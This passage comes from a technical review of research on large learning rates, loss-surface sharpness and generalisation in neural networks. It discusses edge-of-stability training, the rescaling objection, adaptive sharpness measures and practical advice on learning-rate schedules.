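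Real networks behaved similarly. The experiments used squared error and measured curvature by the largest eigenvalue of the neural tangent kernel, a matrix of inner products between the gradients of the outputs. In wide networks, this eigenvalue is close to the sharpness. In a fully connected network trained on handwritten digits and a Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, learning rates above 2/λ₀ made the loss rise for fewer than ten steps while the curvature fell below 2/η. Networks with ReLU units could train at rates up to about 12/λ₀, three times the limit in the simple model. When all runs had the same number of steps, the best test accuracy always came from a rate between 2/λ₀ and this maximum.

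### Steps or training time

Giving every run the same number of steps favours large learning rates, so Lewkowycz and colleagues also compared runs with the same training time, measured as the learning rate times the number of steps. Every run then finished with a period at the same low rate. The Wide ResNet trained for 3,360/η steps at learning rate η, then for 4,800 steps at 0.035. At its critical rate, η = 0.14, the first period took 24,000 steps.

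After this correction, the Wide ResNet still did best above the critical rate, but the benefit disappeared in a plain convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10. That network's accuracy was about the same at all rates up to the maximum and had no relation to the measured curvature. Large steps did save computation and lower the curvature in that network.

When a Wide ResNet was trained on CIFAR-100, the runs with larger learning rates were more accurate only in the final period, after the rate was lowered. Before that, the accuracy curves for different rates nearly coincided at equal training times.

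Large steps can also help without sampling noise. In a fully connected network trained with full batches on only 512 images of digits, test accuracy was highest at a learning rate near 12/λ₀. These runs ended when the network classified every training image correctly or after a fixed training time.

### Sparser features

With SGD, large steps also affect the noise. Andriushchenko, Varre and colleagues (2022), in *SGD with Large Step Sizes Learns Sparse Features*, rewrite an SGD step on one random example as a full-batch step with random errors added to the targets. For squared error and n examples, the average variance of these errors is

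2(n − 1)L

where L is the current training loss. If the steps are so large that the weights keep bouncing between the valley walls, the loss levels off above zero and the noise continues at a roughly constant strength. SGD then behaves much like training with label noise, although nobody has added any. Here the two rival accounts work together, with bouncing keeping up the noise and the noise driving the drift.

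The researchers expected this drift to simplify the network's features, and tested this by training DenseNet-100, a deep image network, without weight decay on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. At two layers, they measured the average share of neurons that were active on an image, counting neurons with nearly identical responses as one. In the basic setting, without momentum or data augmentation (random changes to the training images), small steps gave a test error of about 60% on CIFAR-100, compared with 35% for large steps that were later reduced. Small steps typically left 50–60% of the features active in the later layer, compared with 10–20% for large steps. Keeping the learning rate high for longer before lowering it reduced both the share of active features and the test error, while the training loss stayed roughly level.

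A weak baseline accounts for part of the accuracy gap. In networks trained with small steps, the early and middle layers stayed close to their random starting weights, so they learned few features. Andriushchenko and colleagues leave open whether sparsity causes the better accuracy on natural images.

In their diagonal linear networks, large steps without sampling noise did not generally produce the sparsest solution, in agreement with Even and colleagues. In a regression with one input, a very high learning rate simplified the function so much that it could no longer fit all the training points.

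### Spurious correlations and pruning

Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, propose a mechanism that does not involve flatness. A spurious correlation is a pattern that predicts the label in the training data but not elsewhere. In their version of Colored MNIST, for example, a digit's colour matches its label in 97.5% of the training images. A network can fit most of these images by learning colour, which is easier to learn than shape, but a network that does so will fail on a test set where colour and label are unrelated.

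They trained networks at constant learning rates until the networks classified every training image correctly. Higher rates gave better accuracy on test sets without the spurious pattern. They also made the networks easier to compress, so that the networks kept more of this accuracy when between 10% and 90% of their neurons or filters were removed. The results held across fully connected, convolutional and residual networks, and for a Swin Transformer fine-tuned on photographs of faces. On ResNet18, high learning rates did at least as well as changes to batch size, momentum or weight penalties, and at least as well as a version of SAM, the method that seeks flat minima.

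Their explanation begins with the fact that large steps make the weights and outputs grow quickly. Early in training, the network relies on the spurious pattern, so it becomes confidently right on most images and confidently wrong on the exceptions. Cross-entropy penalises confident errors heavily. For a two-class problem in which 2.5% of the images are exceptions, the effect is as follows:

| Size of the network's output | Loss on a typical image | Loss on an exception | Exceptions' share of the total loss |
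|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | 1.31 | 10% |
| 5 | 0.0067 | 5.01 | 95% |

As the outputs grow, a few exceptions dominate the loss, and the resulting large updates disrupt the part of the network that relies on colour. With small steps, the network can keep that part and memorise the exceptions separately. The peak share of the loss from exceptions during training correlated strongly with final accuracy on the unbiased test sets, which supports this explanation.

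The same mechanism may help on ordinary datasets, which contain hidden shortcuts such as the backgrounds that usually appear with an object. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, networks trained at high learning rates based their predictions more on the outlines of objects and less on backgrounds and textures. Barsbey and colleagues report similar effects for a ResNet18 trained on ImageNet-1k, which has about 1.3 million training images. But nobody has labelled the spurious features in these datasets, so the evidence here relies on indirect estimates of which pixels influenced each prediction.

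### Lower sharpness without better accuracy

Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2022), in *On the Maximum Hessian Eigenvalue and Generalization*, trained a VGG-11 network without batch normalisation on CIFAR-10 at many learning rates to separate flatness from the other effects of large steps. They stopped each run at 99% training accuracy. With batches of 100, higher rates gave lower sharpness and better test accuracy, as the flatness explanation predicts. With batches of 5,000, higher rates still lowered the sharpness, which stayed close to 2/η, but beyond some point they no longer improved test accuracy. The transition was gradual across intermediate batch sizes.

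Sharpness was lower with small batches, but some small-batch runs ended with sharpness similar to that of large-batch runs and were still much more accurate. This counts against the explanation that flatness helps only when sharpness is low enough.

Kaur and colleagues changed the sharpness in several other ways:

- **Batch size and learning rate together.** Raising both by the same factor, for instance from a batch of 100 at η = 0.005 to a batch of 500 at η = 0.025, lowered the sharpness but left the accuracy about the same.
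- **SAM.** A stronger setting lowered the sharpness at both batch sizes. It improved accuracy with small batches and slightly reduced it with large ones.
- **Dropout.** This method switches off random neurons during training. High dropout rates lowered the sharpness, but excessive ones harmed accuracy.
- **Batch normalisation.** With large batches, it improved accuracy at high learning rates without lowering the sharpness.

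The experiments confirm that large learning rates help small-batch SGD and lower the sharpness at every batch size, but they also show that lowering the sharpness is not enough to improve accuracy. The ratio of learning rate to batch size, which sets the strength of the gradient noise, predicted accuracy better. The full-batch gain on 512 digits shows that accuracy can also improve without this noise, though that experiment was very small.

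### The rescaling objection

Sharpness also depends on how a network stores a function in its weights. Multiplying a ReLU unit's input by a positive number α multiplies its output by α. Multiplying all the weights of one layer by α and dividing the next layer's weights by α therefore leaves every prediction unchanged. But it multiplies the curvature along the second layer's weights by α² and divides the curvature along the first layer's by α². With α = 10, some curvatures become a hundred times larger.

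Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues used this in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (2017) to prove that, in a network with one hidden ReLU layer, every minimum with a nonzero Hessian has arbitrarily sharp equivalents that generalise just as well. Flatness can also be defined as the volume of the connected region around a minimum where the loss stays nearly constant, but that volume is infinite at every minimum of such a network, so it cannot be used to rank them.

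High sharpness therefore does not imply poor generalisation. However, the proof uses unbalanced weights that training would be unlikely to reach, as Kaur and colleagues point out. For a given learning rate, most of these weights are also points where gradient descent could not settle. Sharpness might still predict generalisation among the networks that training produces.

### Measures that ignore rescaling

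One reply is to use adaptive sharpness, which measures how much the loss rises when each weight changes by a small fraction of its own value. At any point on the curve of minima ab = 1, raising a by a small fraction s and b by a small fraction t raises the product by about s + t. The loss becomes about (s + t)²/2, whose largest curvature in s and t is 2. Moving from (4, ¼) to (1, 1) therefore lowers the ordinary sharpness from about 16 to 2 but leaves the curvature in s and t unchanged. A measure of generalisation should stay the same here, because the predictions do too.

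In *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023) tested adaptive sharpness on several large groups of networks, comparing only networks with the same architecture and training set. They used a rank correlation over pairs of networks, which is 1 if the sharper network always has the higher test error, 0 if it does so half the time, and −1 if it never does.

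| Networks | What differed between them | Correlation of sharpness with test error |
|---|---|---|
| 56 vision Transformers trained on ImageNet | Augmentation, weight decay, dropout, fine-tuning rate | Near zero or negative |
| 72 versions of CLIP, an image-and-text model, 71 of them fine-tuned on ImageNet | Learning rate, training length, weight decay, augmentation | No useful prediction on ImageNet, negative on altered test sets |
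| 50 versions of BERT, a language model, fine-tuned on sentence pairs | Random seed only | At most 0.04 |
| ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10 | Learning rate, SAM, augmentation | 0.30 in one comparison, −0.36 in another |
| Vision Transformers trained on CIFAR-10 | Learning rate, SAM, augmentation | As low as −0.68 |

A correlation of −0.68 means that the sharper network had the lower error in about 84% of pairs. On one set of unusual sentences, the BERT networks' error rates ranged from 45% to 95%, yet sharpness did not predict which networks did better.

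The last two groups include only those networks, out of 200 of each type, that had at most 1% training error, so that the measurements were close to minima. Among ResNets trained with the same augmentation, flatter networks generalised better. This relation did not hold across different kinds of augmentation, and the Transformers did not show it consistently even when the augmentation was the same.

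In both types of network, higher learning rates correlated with lower adaptive sharpness. This extends the second claim to a measure that rescaling doesn't affect, and may explain why earlier studies found that flatness predicts generalisation. If a study mainly varies the learning rate, and higher rates help for some other reason, flatness will still correlate with accuracy.

Even in a simple model, the right measure of sharpness depends on the task. In diagonal linear networks, average-case adaptive sharpness favours sparse solutions, as the trace did earlier, while worst-case adaptive sharpness favours dense ones, as the ordinary sharpness did. Wen and colleagues also found that the flattest solutions that fit the training data exactly generalise in some small ReLU networks but not in others.

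Researchers continue to propose better measures of sharpness. *Rényi Sharpness* (2025) reports that a measure based on the entropy of the Hessian's eigenvalues correlates strongly with generalisation, but notes that measures with the same invariance can differ in how well they predict it. Ahmed, Sarmah and Dutta (2026), in *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD Toward Flat Minima*, divide the Hessian by the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly the predictions respond to each change in the weights. Their measure tracked generalisation better than ordinary sharpness in small networks trained on digits and CIFAR-10. However, their theory requires the Fisher matrix to be invertible, which it is not if the weights can change without affecting any prediction, as they can under rescaling. The practical version adds a constant to avoid division by zero and is only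 approximately invariant.

*On progressive sharpening, flat minima and generalisation* (MacDonald, Valmadre and Lucey, 2023) suggests that flatness helps a network generalise only when it makes the network's outputs less sensitive to small changes in its inputs. In experiments with several regularisation methods, this sensitivity tracked the generalisation gap better than sharpness did. The link between sharpness and this sensitivity is an assumption, and it can fail, partly because the curvature does not depend on how sensitive the first layer is to its inputs.

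### Flatland: the largest steps that still converge

If flatter solutions always generalised better, we could simply push gradient descent towards the lowest possible sharpness. Galli, Fox and colleagues (2026) came close to this in *Flatland* while looking for the largest steps with which gradient descent still converges.

They chose a new learning rate at every step. Their method starts from a trial value and doubles it while the resulting loss is acceptable, or halves it until the loss becomes acceptable. An ordinary search of this kind accepts only steps that lower the loss, but theirs compares the new loss with a reference value that can be higher than the current loss, so the loss may rise for a while. They proved that the gradient still tends to zero if the loss has a lower bound and the set of weights whose loss is no higher than the starting loss is closed and bounded.

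The experiments trained six architectures on full batches of 5,000 images from each of four datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, house numbers and handwritten letters. The architectures included a fully connected network, ResNet-34, Wide ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and VGG-11. The main experiments used squared error. The product of learning rate and sharpness was often above 2 from the beginning, so training reached the edge of stability without a long period of progressive sharpening. With the ordinary search, by contrast, the sharpness kept rising and the steps kept shrinking.

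In many runs, the large steps brought the sharpness down to exactly 2/K, where K is the number of classes. This is the lowest possible value for any network whose last layer adds a bias, an adjustable constant, to each output. The squared error is an average over K outputs, so its second derivative with respect to one of these constants is always 2/K. The sharpness is the largest curvature in any direction, so it cannot be below 2/K, which is 0.2 for ten classes and 0.02 for 100.

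Some runs reached this value within about 100 steps and then stopped learning. With ten classes, their loss stayed near 0.09, which is what a network gets by assigning 0.1 to every class:

(0.9² + 9 × 0.1²)/10 = 0.09

These networks were near saddle points. At a saddle point the gradient is zero, as at a minimum, but the loss curves downwards in some directions and upwards in others. The Hessian had K eigenvalues equal to 2/K and smaller ones, some positive and some negative. In at least one layer, more than 95% of the neurons output almost zero. The hidden layers therefore received almost no gradient, and training changed little except the constants in the last layer. The loss was extremely flat because most of the weights had almost no effect on the networks' output.

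Other runs came close to 2/K later, after 1,200 steps or more, and stayed slightly above it. They often reached a very low training loss and high test accuracy. To turn the first kind of run into the second, Galli and colleagues capped the learning rate below K. A rate of η holds the sharpness near 2/η, so a rate of K would push it to the minimum of 2/K, while a lower rate lets the weights stay in slightly sharper valleys. With the cap, runs that had been stuck trained successfully. A ResNet-34 trained on house numbers, for example, reached a lower training loss and higher test accuracy with the cap than with another adaptive method that uses second derivatives to choose its steps.

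The stuck networks show that large steps can lower the sharpness by destroying useful features, at least when the weights reach very flat regions too early. They do not show that a flatter minimum generalises worse than a sharper one with the same loss, because they had not fitted the training data. Galli and colleagues found similar failures with SGD, vision Transformers and cross-entropy, but they caution that 5,000 images are too few to settle how the methods compare in test accuracy.

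### Better networks at sharper minima

Among networks that fit their data, the more accurate ones are often sharper. Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025), in *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, trained ResNet, VGG and vision Transformer models on CIFAR and TinyImageNet, with and without weight decay, data augmentation and SAM. They used the same random seeds in each condition and measured sharpness in three ways, two of which are designed not to change when layers are rescaled.

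The regularised networks usually ended at sharper minima than the unregularised ones, but they often generalised better, gave more reliable probabilities and were more robust to corrupted images. Even SAM often led to sharper minima by these measures. The result held for two networks, with 240 minima each, at both learning rates (0.001 and 0.01) and both batch sizes (128 and 256).

The relation between flatness and generalisation depended on which networks were compared, as in the ResNet experiments of Andriushchenko and colleagues. Flatter minima went with smaller generalisation gaps among unregularised networks, but not among networks trained with both augmentation and SAM. Mason-Williams and colleagues suggest that sharpness reflects the complexity of the function a network has learned. In artificial two-class problems, networks that classified new points perfectly could still become sharper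 as the classes moved closer together, because the boundary between them had to be more precise.

Differences in training loss may explain part of the result, because an unregularised network trained with cross-entropy can look flat merely by assigning very high probability to its training labels. This would also make flatness a poor guide to quality. The study did not test very large learning rates, so it bears on whether flatness explains good generalisation but not on whether large steps produce it.

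### Choosing a learning rate and when to lower it

For image classifiers trained from scratch with small or moderate batches, these experiments support trying learning rates close to the largest one that trains reliably, keeping the rate high for a substantial part of the run, and lowering it at the end. Accuracy at the high rate is a poor guide to when to lower the rate, as Ma and colleagues' test of decay timing also suggests.

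With very large batches, a high rate may speed up training without improving accuracy, and a comparison at a fixed number of steps can make faster training look like better generalisation. Training the low-rate runs for longer can show whether they actually generalise worse. Very low sharpness is not evidence that the rate was well chosen, and a network that stays at the accuracy of random guessing may need a lower rate rather than more time.

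Fine-tuning is different because the starting weights already contain useful features. In the CLIP experiments, higher learning rates were associated with higher error on sketches and other altered versions of ImageNet. Smaller steps changed the original features less, and those features came from a much larger and more varied dataset.

Most controlled comparisons of learning rates use CIFAR or smaller images, often with squared error, no momentum or only a few thousand examples. The main exceptions are Barsbey and colleagues' experiments on ImageNet and face images. The language-model evidence on flatness comes from 50 versions of BERT that all used the same learning rate, so we cannot infer from it whether larger steps would have helped them generalise.
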